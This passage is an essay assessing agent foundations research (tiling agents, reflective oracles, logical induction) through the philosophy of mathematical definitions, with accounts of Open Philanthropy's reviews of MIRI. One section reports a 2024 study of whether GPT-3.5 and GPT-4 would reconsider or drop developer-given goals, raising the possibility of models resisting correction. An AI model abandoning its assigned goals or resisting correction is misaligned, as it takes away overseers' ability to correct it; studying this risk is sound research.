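Under Hallett's criterion and use-novelty, a theory earns credit for what it solves or implies, but the main product of several agent foundations papers is a definition. Mathematicians often treat finding the right definition as an achievement in itself. In *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, Tappenden quotes a textbook by Michael Spivak about Stokes' theorem, a central result of calculus in several dimensions. The hard work went into defining the theorem's terms properly, and Spivak says the theorem is trivial as a result but has significant consequences.

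Philosophers of mathematics paid little attention to such work for most of the twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* (2026), they concentrated on set theory, arithmetic and how anyone can know about abstract objects. A newer movement, influenced by Lakatos, also studies fruitfulness, explanation and progress.

### The Legendre symbol

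Tappenden's main example comes from number theory. A whole number n is a square modulo a prime p if some square leaves the same remainder as n on division by p. For example, 5 is a square modulo 11, because 4² = 16 leaves remainder 5. For two different odd primes p and q, the law of quadratic reciprocity connects two questions that look unrelated, whether p is a square modulo q and whether q is a square modulo p. The answers differ if both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, and agree otherwise. Since 5 is a square modulo 11, 11 must therefore be a square modulo 5. But 3 and 7 both leave remainder 3 on division by 4, and 7 is a square modulo 3 while 3 is not a square modulo 7.

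The Legendre symbol (n/p) puts the law into one line. It equals 1 if n is a square modulo p, −1 if n is not, and 0 if p divides n. The law then becomes

(p/q) × (q/p) = (−1)^((p − 1)(q − 1)/4).

For 3 and 7 the exponent is 3, so the product is −1. The symbol also shortens proofs. Gauss's first proof of the law had eight cases, which Dirichlet reduced to two by using a slight generalisation of the symbol.

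The symbol may be merely convenient. Its definition has three clauses, so the case distinctions may only have moved from the theorem into the notation. Tappenden points out that anyone could "unify" the theories of milkshakes and Saturn by inventing a word for things that are either a milkshake or Saturn.

Unlike an arbitrary label, the symbol is multiplicative, meaning that (mn/p) = (m/p) × (n/p), so the product of two non-squares is always a square. Modulo 7, for example, 3 and 5 are non-squares, and their product, 15, leaves remainder 1, which is a square.

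Later generalisations are stronger evidence. Mathematicians looked for similar laws about cubes and higher powers, and had to extend the number system to find them. In 1900 Hilbert listed finding the most general reciprocity law as one of his central problems, and number theorists regard Artin's reciprocity law as a landmark solution. Artin's law uses a function, the Artin symbol, that assigns to each suitable prime a symmetry of an enlarged number system. Suppose we enlarge the fractions by adding √5. The new system has two symmetries. The first leaves every number alone, and the second swaps √5 with −√5. The Artin symbol of 11 is the first symmetry, because 5 is a square modulo 11, and the Artin symbol of 7 is the second, because 5 is not a square modulo 7. If we write 1 for the first symmetry and −1 for the second, we get the Legendre symbol back.

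Tappenden concludes that the symbol is natural, and that its naturalness is a mathematical discovery nobody could have made by inspecting the form of the definition. The generalisation matters because it connects quadratic reciprocity with dividing circles into equal parts, complex analysis and other subjects that had seemed to have little to do with it. Generalising is not enough by itself, since anyone can invent a broader function that includes a given one.

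A familiar definition can also be less important than an alternative. At school, a number above 1 is prime if only 1 and the number itself divide it. For ordinary whole numbers, this is equivalent to the property that if the number divides a product, it divides one of the factors. But the two properties are not equivalent among numbers of the form a + b√−5. There 2 has no proper factors, yet it divides 6 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5) without dividing either bracket. Algebraic number theorists now use "prime" for the property about products, because the most significant facts about primes depend on it. *Conceptual engineering for mathematical concepts* (Tanswell, 2018) sets out Lakatos's view that mathematical concepts can be improved, and argues that they have "open texture", which roughly means that a definition can't settle every future case in advance.

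### Concepts that solve no old problem

The Legendre symbol helped mathematicians solve problems they already had. In *The importance of mathematical conceptualisation*, Corfield considers concepts that mainly reorganise what people know, and reports that some mathematicians worry their colleagues overvalue results relative to concepts. The computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem settled a famous question, yet many mathematicians feel that it achieved little because it explained so little. Groupoids, the networks of reversible journeys mentioned earlier, explain more, but Corfield finds no clear case in which they solved a famous old problem.

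A simple example shows what groupoids offer. Topologists study a space through the loops that start and end at a fixed base point, and a standard theorem lets them work out the loops of a space from those of two overlapping pieces. The method fails for a circle made of two overlapping arcs, a case it ought to handle, because the arcs overlap in two separate places and the base point can be in only one of them. If we allow two base points, one in each overlap, and include paths between them, the method works and the result is a groupoid. Topologists already knew the answer for the circle, so this earns no credit under Hallett's criterion. Corfield thinks Lakatos would have approved of counting the failure as something like a heuristic counterexample.

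Critics object that a connected groupoid is only a group plus an arbitrary choice of routes. Defenders answer that the same argument would dismiss finite-dimensional vector spaces, which are classified by their dimension alone. This answers the criticism but doesn't show that groupoids are worth having. Independent rediscovery is better evidence, because people who don't know of one another's work can't be following the same fashion. After Brandt introduced groupoids in 1926, researchers in about ten other areas found their own reasons to use them, and George Mackey effectively reinvented them as "virtual groups". More than a dozen people devised a related concept, the Lie pseudoalgebra, in almost identical form and under different names.

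### Four ways to justify a definition

Werndl studied how mathematicians justify definitions of randomness in ergodic theory, which concerns the long-run behaviour of changing systems. She found four kinds of justification:

- *Proof-generated*: the proof of a valued conjecture needs the definition.
- *Natural-world-justified*: the definition captures an informal idea that helps people describe or understand the natural world.
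- *Condition-justified*: the definition is equivalent, in a natural way, to a condition that mathematicians had already specified and valued.
- *Redundancy-justified*: the definition leaves out a requirement that the others already imply. Many textbooks on measure theory, for example, require a family of sets to be closed under complements and countable unions, and omit countable intersections because they follow.

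One definition can have several justifications. A system is *weakly mixing* if, roughly, any event is nearly independent of almost any event far enough in the past. The definition describes a kind of unpredictability that may occur in the weather, so it is natural-world-justified.

The definition of weak mixing is also condition-justified. A system is *ergodic* if it can't be split into two sizeable parts that never exchange states. In 1932 Eberhard Hopf asked which systems remain ergodic when paired with a copy of themselves, and the answer was the weakly mixing ones. Rotating a circle repeatedly by an irrational fraction of a full turn is ergodic, but a point on the circle and a point on its copy stay the same distance apart forever, so the pair isn't ergodic and the rotation isn't weakly mixing. Bernard Koopman and John von Neumann reached an equivalent definition in the same year from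 a question about the frequencies present in a system, which make up its spectrum.

*Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy* is the greatest average amount of information that a system can produce per step. An endless series of fair coin tosses produces 1 bit per toss, and one of fair die rolls produces log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, per roll. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai wanted to measure how random a system is, which is a natural-world justification. They also wanted to make progress on a conjecture that two systems can have matching spectra without being essentially the same. Systems that are essentially the same must have equal entropy. The coin and the die have matching spectra but different entropies, so they are not essentially the same, and the conjecture is true. The definition is therefore also proof-generated, and it is the only one of the main definitions of randomness Werndl examined that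 is.

Werndl argues that Lakatos missed the last three kinds, and the fact that different arguments can justify the same definition in different ways. She finds these kinds even in the subjects he took his examples from. Lakatos never said how widely he meant his account to apply, so it isn't clear how large a mistake this was.

Werndl also warns against giving a definition the wrong justification. Robert Batterman and Lawrence Sklar each justified the same technical definition of a random system by saying it captures an intuitive idea of randomness. But she could find no intuitive motivation for part of the definition, and its real merit was that it is equivalent to another definition.

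### Justifying the definitions in agent foundations

The *tiling condition* requires an agent to approve building successors that reason as it does and share its goals. Its justification is closest to the natural-world kind, because the condition expresses an informal idea of stable self-improvement. But the procrastination paradox shows that an early version did not capture that idea well, since a line of agents whose goal is to have a button pressed could satisfy it and never press the button. The condition isn't proof-generated, although some of the workarounds are, such as the symbol κ. Nor has anyone shown that it is equivalent to something people already valued. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent won't prefer to modify itself if it satisfies their five assumptions, but they don't prove that every agent without that preference satisfies them.

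The definition of a reflective oracle is proof-generated, most clearly in its rule for ties. It is also partly condition-justified, because it is equivalent to Nash equilibrium, which game theorists had valued since the 1950s. But that equivalence covers only the queries that agents make when choosing their moves, not the whole definition. Having a grain of truth was also a valuable condition beforehand, but reflective oracles are not equivalent to it, because a different oracle can also provide it.

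The logical induction criterion rests on the informal idea that nobody with limited time should be able to make unlimited money from a good reasoner's beliefs. This is natural-world justification only if ideal reasoning counts as part of the natural world, but the idea was certainly valuable before the criterion was published in 2016. The requirement that traders respond continuously to prices is proof-generated.

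The logical induction criterion implies twelve desiderata, but this does not make it condition-justified, because Werndl's definition requires an equivalence. A reasoner might satisfy all twelve and still be open to exploitation by some trader. Ordinary probability has such an equivalence, since a reasoner is safe from Dutch books exactly when its beliefs obey the laws of probability. A comparable theorem for logical induction would greatly strengthen the case for the definition, especially as several of the desiderata are decades old. Without one, the extra properties are what Werndl calls good features, which support a definition that people already have some reason to study.

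### Signs of fruitfulness

If a definition is fruitful, people should reach it by several routes. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church, Turing and others defined computability in very different ways that turned out to describe the same functions. Nothing as striking has happened in agent foundations. Logical induction came from two separate goals, coherence and learning statistical patterns, but the same small group pursued both. Different oracles lead to a grain of truth, which suggests that the grain of truth is a more robust concept than the reflective oracle, and that the reflective oracle is one good tool for obtaining it.

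A fruitful definition should also have links to older fields. All three definitions do, but many of the links are borrowed tools. The tiling research uses Löb's theorem from logic, and logical induction uses a fixed-point theorem from topology and a betting argument from the philosophy of probability. A link is better evidence of fruitfulness when the new work helps answer questions in the older field. Soares describes MIRI's best results as low-hanging fruit "on strange branches", citing Löb's theorem and reflective oracles, unusual tools that answered existing questions in game theory. It's harder to name an existing question in logic or statistics that logical induction has answered.

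The remaining sign is that people outside the original group value or use the definition. There is a fair amount of mixed evidence on this.

### The reviews of 2016 and 2017

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results and received five. Technical advisers and outside academics reviewed four of them. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth, logical induction, and asked for confidentiality, so only one Open Philanthropy staff member and one adviser assessed it.

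Reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It had considered a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, but recommended $500,000. MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative". The main exception was the paper that implemented model polymorphism in a proof-checking program. Its outside reviewer estimated that about twenty people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately.

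In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one academic asked why the properties in the central definition of *Inductive Coherence* were the "right" ones, much as Tappenden questions the Legendre symbol. For example, the definition includes a condition on sequences in which each sentence implies the next, and the reviewer saw no reason why real decision makers should care about such sequences. Another reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier ones did not. Soares agreed that the lack of such examples was a weakness.

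Soares agreed that the paper was not very compelling on its own, and was more interested in how hard it was to combine coherence with learning statistical patterns. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers, who was not optimistic about the paper, could imagine something more exciting coming from the attempt. Logical induction did combine coherence with learning statistical patterns, so *Inductive Coherence* looks better as a step towards that definition than it did by itself. Soares already knew of this result, so he wasn't making a forecast. The adviser's remark is closer to a forecast if the adviser had not yet heard of the result.

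MIRI correctly predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research had made progress. That is a fair reason not to treat the reviews as proof of failure. But if outsiders can recognise progress only after long conversations with the researchers, their reactions can't provide much evidence of progress either. The reviews also didn't cover the papers on reflective oracles; Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection of papers that favoured newer staff.

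A year later, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, as described in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017). The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom others in the field regard as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical research. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. The review is evidence that logical induction was better than the earlier papers, but the reviewer's enthusiasm is unlikely to be typical, since it was so hard to find.

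### Agents that predict themselves

Reflective oracles have since received more active support from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a paper by a team mostly at Google. The goal was a theory of many interacting learning systems. Standard methods improve an agent's behaviour using past data, which works poorly when the other agents are also learning. To predict them, an agent has to take into account that they are predicting it.

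The team's agents therefore predict their own actions along with everything else. They treat themselves as part of the world, an approach the team credits to a 2019 paper by Demski and Garrabrant. To make the predictions consistent, the team builds on research using reflective oracles, which it calls a "landmark mathematical construction".

An agent that predicts itself can treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before, suppose an agent believes that the other player will match its choice with probability r, whichever choice it makes. Its expected scores are

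cooperate: 2r
defect: r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r.

Cooperation is better when r is above ¾. Two identical copies have r = 1, so they would cooperate, much as Rapoport had argued. The usual objection is that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

The team defines new kinds of equilibrium for agents that reason this way, and proves that its agents approach one of them if they have a grain of truth. It also gives a reason to expect agents to be similar, which is that a world in which two agents run the same program has a shorter description than one in which they run different programs, so a prior that favours short descriptions favours the first. Unlike the agents in earlier results such as FairBot, these agents don't have to read one another's code.

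This is good evidence that reflective oracles are fruitful, because people with a different aim used them to develop further concepts. But the team was not entirely separate from earlier work, since one member, Marcus Hutter, also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Wyeth and colleagues, and both papers extend his theory of ideal agents. The new work is theoretical, so it doesn't show that reflective oracles help anyone build a working system.

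### Hindsight, taste and small communities

*History of mathematics illuminates philosophy of mathematics* (2024) describes fruitfulness as a prediction, usually tacit, that an approach will lead to further discoveries. It distinguishes a method, which works more widely, from a trick, which works in one case. Often nobody can tell whether a new idea is a method or a trick until much later. Almost two centuries passed, for example, between Euler's work on quadratic reciprocity and Artin's law. Fruitfulness is therefore a poor test for a funder who has to decide this year.

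Researchers could reduce the problem by making explicit, dated predictions. In 2016, a supporter of reflective oracles could have correctly predicted that a group with different aims would develop new concepts from them within ten years. A similar prediction made in 2013 about the tiling condition would have been less accurate, since Demski and others close to MIRI have produced most of the later work on it.

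Judgements of naturalness may also be a matter of taste. Corfield quotes a textbook that calls groupoids an "interesting curiosity", while the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota counted them among the key ideas of contemporary mathematics. Gauss complained that existing proofs of quadratic reciprocity came from sources too remote to be natural. Many number theorists now find a proof based on dividing the circle particularly natural.

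Tappenden answers that mathematicians can give detailed mathematical reasons for such verdicts. The Legendre symbol is a special case of the Artin symbol regardless of anyone's taste. But taste does affect which generalisations people find interesting, and Corfield observes that mathematicians differ in how much weight they give to unifying fields, finding applications and solving old problems. Someone who cares mainly about applications can accept every theorem about reflective oracles and still think them unimportant.

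The size of the community is a bigger concern for agent foundations. The case for the Legendre symbol draws on work by mathematicians in many specialities, whereas in agent foundations the people who write a definition are often the ones who judge it natural and develop it further. Among Open Philanthropy's advisers, Paul Christiano had thought about the relevant topics the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that his optimism might come from a deeper understanding. It could also be a selection effect, since people who find a subject promising are more likely to keep thinking about it, and Christiano had collaborated with MIRI.

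Outsiders can undervalue a good definition. Alain Connes thought that mathematicians looked down on groupoids, probably because of the "oid" in the name, and Soares says that the intuitions behind MIRI's choice of problems are very hard to convey. So neither a small group's enthusiasm nor outsiders' indifference is strong evidence of a definition's value. Use by people who had no stake in the definition is stronger evidence, and of the three, reflective oracles have the best record of such use so far.

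## Whether the theorems capture the problems that motivated them

Even a definition that outsiders adopt may fail to express the problem that prompted it. Suppose a company defines a program as "safe" if it has fewer than a million lines of code. A computer could then prove that thousands of programs are safe, but nobody should find this reassuring. To judge whether a theorem solves an informal problem, we have to check that it is true and that its terms mean what the problem requires, and a proof checker can help only with the first.

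### When an informal result counts against a formal theory

Lakatos discussed this problem in *A Renaissance of Empiricism in the Recent Philosophy of Mathematics* (submitted in 1967, published posthumously in 1976), where he contrasts two pictures of mathematics. In the Euclidean picture, mathematicians are certain of their axioms and therefore of the theorems they derive from them. In the *quasi-empirical* picture, which Lakatos preferred, they are surer of some of the consequences than of the axioms, and a false consequence counts against the axioms. *The Quasi-Empirical Epistemology of Mathematics* (Shi, 2022) describes how Bertrand Russell came to a similar view. If the axioms of logic turned out to contradict simple arithmetic, people would probably change the axioms and keep the arithmetic.

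A *logical falsifier* of a theory is a contradiction that follows from its axioms. A *heuristic falsifier* is an informal result that conflicts with a formal theory meant to capture it. According to Currie's *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics* (1979), Lakatos was willing to call a formal theory refuted when one of its theorems contradicts the informal theory it formalizes.

We can see the difference by adding to Peano arithmetic the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The resulting theory has no logical falsifier, because the extra axiom produces no contradiction. But it proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1. We have good informal reasons to think no such proof exists, so we should reject the theory as an account of ordinary numbers.

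A heuristic falsifier needs an informal theory that people still accept. According to Shi, Lakatos thought that group theory had replaced its informal ancestor too quickly to have any heuristic falsifiers. Currie adds that after Russell's paradox and others like it discredited the informal theory of sets, some argued that no informal facts about sets were left to test a formal theory against. Agent foundations is in a better position, since people have long had opinions about trust, prediction and sensible guessing.

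Shi argues that no informal result is firm enough to refute a mathematical theory. Intuitions vary between mathematicians, who sometimes change them to fit the mathematics. In the nineteenth century, Karl Weierstrass and others found that their definitions allowed a continuous curve to have no definite slope at any point. They saw this as a disaster, but they kept the definitions and eventually stopped finding such curves strange. Shi thinks experience cannot refute a mathematical theory either, because general relativity did not refute Euclidean geometry.

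Lakatos conceded that a heuristic falsifier is a falsifier "only in a Pickwickian sense", meaning an unusual one. It suggests a rival hypothesis, which people can ignore. Teun Koetsier took this to mean that Lakatos could not find anything in mathematics to serve as observations. Shaffer (2015), in *Lakatos’ Quasi-empiricism in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, replies that Lakatos had already found such a thing in imagined objects, such as the odd polyhedra in the classroom dialogue.

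Shi's geometry example actually helps show why heuristic falsifiers matter. Euclid's theorems survived relativity, but the claim that they describe physical space did not. Agent foundations researchers also make both kinds of claim: they prove theorems about formal agents, and they suggest that these theorems help us understand AI systems. An imagined agent that satisfies a definition but still behaves badly can refute the second claim without disproving any theorem.

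### Explication, squeezing and the success of computability

Rudolf Carnap, whose urn problems Lakatos criticised, described in 1950 how scientists replace a vague concept with an exact one. He called this *explication*. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and, if possible, simple. Zoologists, for example, replaced the everyday concept of a fish, an animal that lives in water, with a narrower one that excludes whales. This departed from the old usage, but zoologists can state more general laws about the narrower class.

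Carnap held that an explication is better or worse, not true or false. This is a reasonable standard for agent foundations, since a definition of good reasoning needn't match everything people believe about it. But the standard is easy to meet, because researchers can describe almost any mismatch as a necessary result of making the concept exact.

Georg Kreisel, who had also worked on Henkin's question, devised a stricter test, now called a *squeezing argument*. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) treats it as one form of a more general method of Kreisel's. As Smith explains in *Squeezing arguments* (2010), the test uses two exact conditions, one clearly sufficient for the informal concept to apply and one clearly necessary. For a vague concept such as "tall man", being over seven feet is sufficient and being over five feet is necessary, but the heights in between are uncertain.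 If a theorem shows that everything meeting the necessary condition also meets the sufficient one, no cases lie in between, and the informal concept must cover exactly the same cases as both conditions.

Kreisel's own example was logical validity. An argument written with "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not" is valid if its form alone guarantees that true premises lead to a true conclusion.

1. If a standard proof system derives the conclusion from the premises, the argument is valid, because each rule of the system preserves truth.
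2. If the argument is valid, no reinterpretation in terms of whole numbers can make its premises true and its conclusion false.
3. By a theorem of logic, if no such reinterpretation exists, the proof system derives the conclusion.

For example, "All dogs bark, Rex barks, so Rex is a dog" fails the required condition because it can be reinterpreted as "All multiples of four are even, 6 is even, so 6 is a multiple of four", which has true premises and a false conclusion.

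Computability is the most encouraging precedent for agent foundations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a common version of the thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. The agreement between independent definitions and the failure to find counterexamples both support it. *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (Smith, 2010) argues that a squeezing argument can support it too. Anything a Turing machine can compute is clearly effectively computable, since a person with unlimited time and paper could follow the machine's instructions.

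Finding the required condition is harder. Turing argued that someone following a mechanical procedure can use only finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart, and that the person can take in only a limited amount of writing at a glance. He also assumed a workspace of fixed shape, but people doing sums add sheets of paper and throw others away. Smith therefore looks for a looser condition that still limits how much can happen at each step. The argument succeeds if a theorem shows that Turing machines can compute everything that meets this condition.

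Smith points out, however, that the everyday idea of what "can be computed" is too vague for a squeezing argument, because it leaves open who does the computing, under which laws of physics and how quickly. Before the argument can apply, somebody has to settle on the narrower idea of following simple instructions for any finite time, and people could reasonably have sharpened the everyday idea in another way. Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, adds that accepting the two conditions is not a mathematical step.

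In *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, Rescorla accepts the thesis but denies that Turing analysed the concept of computability. Turing machines work on symbols, so we need a way to match symbols with numbers, and the matching must be computable. An analysis that relies on computable matching is circular. A formal definition can therefore pick out the right cases, which would be enough for engineering purposes, without explaining what the informal concept means.

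### Proof and trust

A doctor's trust in a colleague's diagnosis is a matter of degree. It depends on the colleague's training and past diagnoses, may not extend to investment advice, and weakens after a mistake. By contrast, the parent agent in the Löbian obstacle approves a successor only if it can prove that every action the successor might take will achieve the goal.

The model does keep one important feature of trust, because the parent relies on conclusions it can't predict. But the doctor example shows that trust can be well founded without proof. Proof isn't always enough either. In the procrastination paradox, each agent has a proof that someone will press the button later, and nobody ever does.

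This paradox is the clearest heuristic falsifier in agent foundations. The agents' theories conflict with the fact that the goal fails, but they contain no contradiction, so the paradox isn't a logical falsifier. Their proof that an agent will eventually press the button resembles the proof, in arithmetic with the false axiom, that some number codes a contradiction.

Defenders can reply that Yudkowsky meant the parent to model a stricter kind of assurance than ordinary trust, for systems that modify themselves many times. That is a fair use of explication, but then the obstacle shows only that Löb's theorem limits this stricter assurance. Any wider conclusion about trust between equals needs a separate argument.

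Logical induction's self-trust theorem is closer to the doctor's situation because it allows degrees of confidence. But it doesn't address how a reasoner should come to trust somebody else, which is most of the doctor's problem.

### Prediction with a shared oracle

The results on reflective oracles capture more of the problem that motivated them, at least if that problem is the one Kalai and Lehrer posed. Kalai and Lehrer's question was already a formal one about priors, strategies and best responses, and Wyeth and colleagues answer it in the same terms. Most of what the theorems leave out was lost earlier, when economists represented people as players who calculate perfect best responses to their beliefs.

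Real agents can only approximate the oracle and can't wait for its exact answers. Their approximations may also disagree, because the program that approximates the oracle sometimes withdraws an earlier answer. If two drivers run the same program to choose a side of the road, one for a minute and the other for an hour, the first could get "left" and the second "right". Their answers would agree in the limit, but the drivers have to choose before then.

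The model also gives every player access to the same oracle, so it barely applies to an agent trying to predict a much more capable one. This is a serious omission for AI safety, where people may be the less capable side.

How much these gaps matter depends on the claim. Theorems by Nachbar and by Foster and Young had raised the suspicion that agents cannot both optimise and predict one another well in any rich class of strategies. A single consistent example, however unrealistic, is enough to refute that. Claims about how to build such agents, or about how existing agents behave, would need a model that includes the deadlines and the differences in ability.

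### Guarantees without a deadline

The gap between the theorems and the motivating problem is widest for logical induction, because the informal problem was how to make good guesses before a calculation finishes, and people usually have to make those guesses by a deadline.

A market could price "1 + 1 = 3" at 99 cents for its first thousand years and then follow Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm. It would still be a logical inductor, because the logical induction criterion doesn't rule out any finite record of prices. Nobody would call the market a good reasoner during those thousand years, so meeting the criterion isn't enough for reasoning well by a deadline. A squeezing argument for "reasons well by a given date" therefore can't use the criterion as its sufficient condition.

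Garrabrant and colleagues know this, and computer scientists accept a similar gap when they treat polynomial time as a stand-in for practical computation, as they often do. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* calls this idea the Cobham–Edmonds thesis. A program that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but on an input of size 10 it would take 10¹⁰⁰ steps, far more than any real computer could perform. The concept is still useful because most polynomial-time programs that people write are much faster than this.

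Perhaps natural logical inductors are similarly sensible from early on, and the thousand-year market is as artificial as the n¹⁰⁰ program. The analogy is reasonable, but it lacks the kind of evidence that supports using polynomial time as a guide to practical speed. Computer scientists have timed a vast number of programs. The known logical induction algorithm is too slow for anyone to collect a comparable record of its early guesses.

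### Language models and the Löbian obstacle

Open Philanthropy's reviewers doubted that practical AI systems would meet the Löbian obstacle, and modern language models seem to support their view. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that problems of *reflective stability* are "not obviously present" in current language models. A property of an AI system is reflectively stable if the system would keep it when given the chance to modify itself.

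That observation is the paper's premise, but its experiments suggest the opposite. Lucassen and colleagues suspect that the problems will appear as models get better at long tasks, which require a model to detect when a plan isn't working and return to a higher-level goal. Ideally, a model would reconsider its plan whenever planning afresh from a higher-level goal would change its next action. But a model that follows this rule everywhere may also reconsider the goals its developers gave it, and better planning makes it less safe if it would drop those goals on reflection.

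To test the planning skill, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 quadratic equations to solve. They told the models to try factoring first, which was meant to fail, and to switch to the quadratic formula if necessary. At intervals, they paused the work and asked whether it would be wise to switch methods. GPT-4 became more likely to recommend switching shortly before it did so, roughly as the ideal rule predicts. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern.

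Another experiment used cards from the game Dominion to look for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 had far fewer than GPT-3.5-turbo. Unlike GPT-3.5-turbo, it also chose to remove the circular preference every time it was shown one, under all six wordings of the question. A third experiment, on choosing among three levers with uncertain payouts, found no obvious trend with scale.

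These results are weak evidence about the danger. Making preferences between playing cards more consistent is very different from abandoning a goal such as obeying people. Lucassen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's greater consistency may mean it is settling into stable preferences that still allow people to correct it, or that it is moving towards resisting correction. In preliminary tests for the equation experiment, different ways of asking about a change of method gave significantly different answers, and the researchers picked one wording arbitrarily. Both models are several generations old.

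The results have even less bearing on the Löbian obstacle, which the paper never mentions. The parent in the two-button case can't approve a change that would be fine, while Lucassen and colleagues worry about a system that accepts a change too readily. So the paper gives some support to the broader concern about reflective stability but doesn't suggest that Löb's theorem is involved. Nobody seems to have published a later test for the obstacle itself in a language model.

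The evidence is a little better for a neighbouring theory of idealised reasoners. A commenter on Alex Altair's 2025 post had predicted that language models would approximate an ideal form of Solomonoff's prediction method reasonably well from examples in the prompt alone. The commenter reports that they apparently do, but calls the connection very loose. The theory therefore inspired a prediction that could have failed, although it was about how models predict and not about trust or self-modification.

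### Mathematics, science or neither

The same post started a long dispute about whether agent foundations needs such tests. Altair's full title calls the field "not really math, not really science". The best argument for working without experiments is that researchers already have most of the information they need. Scientists ordinarily observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it, but Altair argues that with AI, people already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and want to know what follows from them. The most important agents also don't exist yet, and it would be reckless to build a dangerous one as an experiment.

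Altair thinks that a few decades of living among agents, combined with intensive discussion with other researchers, is enough experience for a theory of agency, but doesn't claim that someone with no experience of the world could understand agents. Archimedes, for example, could not have discovered the theory of computation, because nothing in his life suggested the concept, but Charles Babbage's contemporaries probably could have, without knowing anything about transistors.

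In a comment on the post, a critic argued that most elegant mathematics never has a practical use, and that people overestimate the odds that it will because they remember the exceptions. The critic added that computation may have been unusually easy to formalise, and that researchers do have people and language models to test their theories on. Both behave like agents in some ways and not in others, and finding out which partly requires observation. If a theory of agency doesn't apply to either, the critic saw little reason to expect it to apply to the first dangerous AI.

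Another commenter defended pure thought, arguing that Galileo, Einstein and Turing all reached important concepts largely by reasoning and that most experiments are forgotten too. The commenter added that a low success rate can be acceptable if the successes are valuable enough. The critic answered that the successful ideas in physics lasted because scientists tested their ideas and discarded the ones that failed.

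Altair's reply narrowed the disagreement by clarifying that "experiments" in the post meant things like running machine-learning code, not every kind of contact with reality. Altair worries constantly about whether assumptions match reality, wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and expects to look for applications once a theory yields strong claims. After more than three years of work, no such theory existed yet.

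Both sides therefore want tests eventually but disagree about when. The critic has the stronger case, because someone who formalises the wrong concept can prove true theorems about it for years without the proofs revealing the mistake. Von Neumann warned of the same danger in subjects that move far from their empirical source. This isn't a reason to stop the work, but a few easy tests along the way would be more useful than Altair's post allows.

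The comparison with Turing also helps Altair less than it seems to. The post describes Turing as trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. A commenter who had read Andrew Hodges's biography recalled instead that Turing designed his machines to answer a question of Hilbert's in pure logic, about whether a mechanical procedure could decide every mathematical problem of a certain kind. If so, Turing had a precise question he could use to test whether his definition of computation was good enough. Agent foundations has few questions as precise, and one of them, the grain of truth problem, came from economists.

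Another commenter suggested that agents may turn out to be more like ecosystems or economies than like computation. Theorists who study such systems often learn from observation what they need to explain. For example, biologists knew that an animal's energy use rises with its size in a regular way before anyone derived the pattern from the network that carries supplies around the body.

*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* proposes a way to prove that agent foundations must fail. Immanuel Kant argued that no definition of God has enough content to prove that God exists. Similarly, the proposed proof would list every level of abstraction at which someone could define an agent and show that each definition has too little content to support the results people want. The post doesn't carry out this proof, and its author marks it as incoherent and under revision.

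Löb's theorem would still hold in a universe with the same mathematics and different physics, and so would the existence of reflective oracles and logical inductors. This generality is part of their appeal, but it also means that these results leave out anything about trust or prediction that depends on what our world is like, such as how often confident experts turn out to be wrong.

### Who would accept a heuristic falsifier

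Researchers quickly accepted the procrastination paradox as a problem and changed their theorems in response. They had good reason to, because the agents failed to achieve their goal, and that failure didn't depend on anyone's feelings about the word "trust". Shi's objection has little force in such a case. Mathematicians could get used to curves without slopes because nothing depended on their old picture of a curve, but someone who needs the button pressed can't accept agents that never press it.

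The thousand-year market is less likely to change minds. Supporters of logical induction already know that the criterion allows it and regard it as a limitation of the theory. People who need answers by a deadline may well regard it as a refutation. Both can be right, because the market counts only against the claim that the criterion describes good reasoning within a fixed time.

Evidence from real systems would be even harder to agree on. An AI company's models might design and approve their own successors for several years, on the basis of tests and past performance, without a serious failure. Critics would then conclude that the Löbian obstacle didn't matter. Defenders could reply that small risks add up over thousands of changes, or that these models were not yet powerful enough for the theory to apply. Either reply might be correct. But if the theory applies only to systems that nobody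 has built, present evidence can't count for or against it.

The remedy is to agree in advance on what would show that a theorem captures the problem that motivated it. For reflective oracles, a test that is fairly easy to run is already possible. Researchers could have learning programs with limited computing power play many different games against one another without a shared source of answers. If the programs usually learned to predict one another, real agents would seem not to need the shared oracle that the proof relies on. If they kept failing in games with several equilibria, where the theory uses the oracle to coordinate the players, the theory would have identified a real difficulty.
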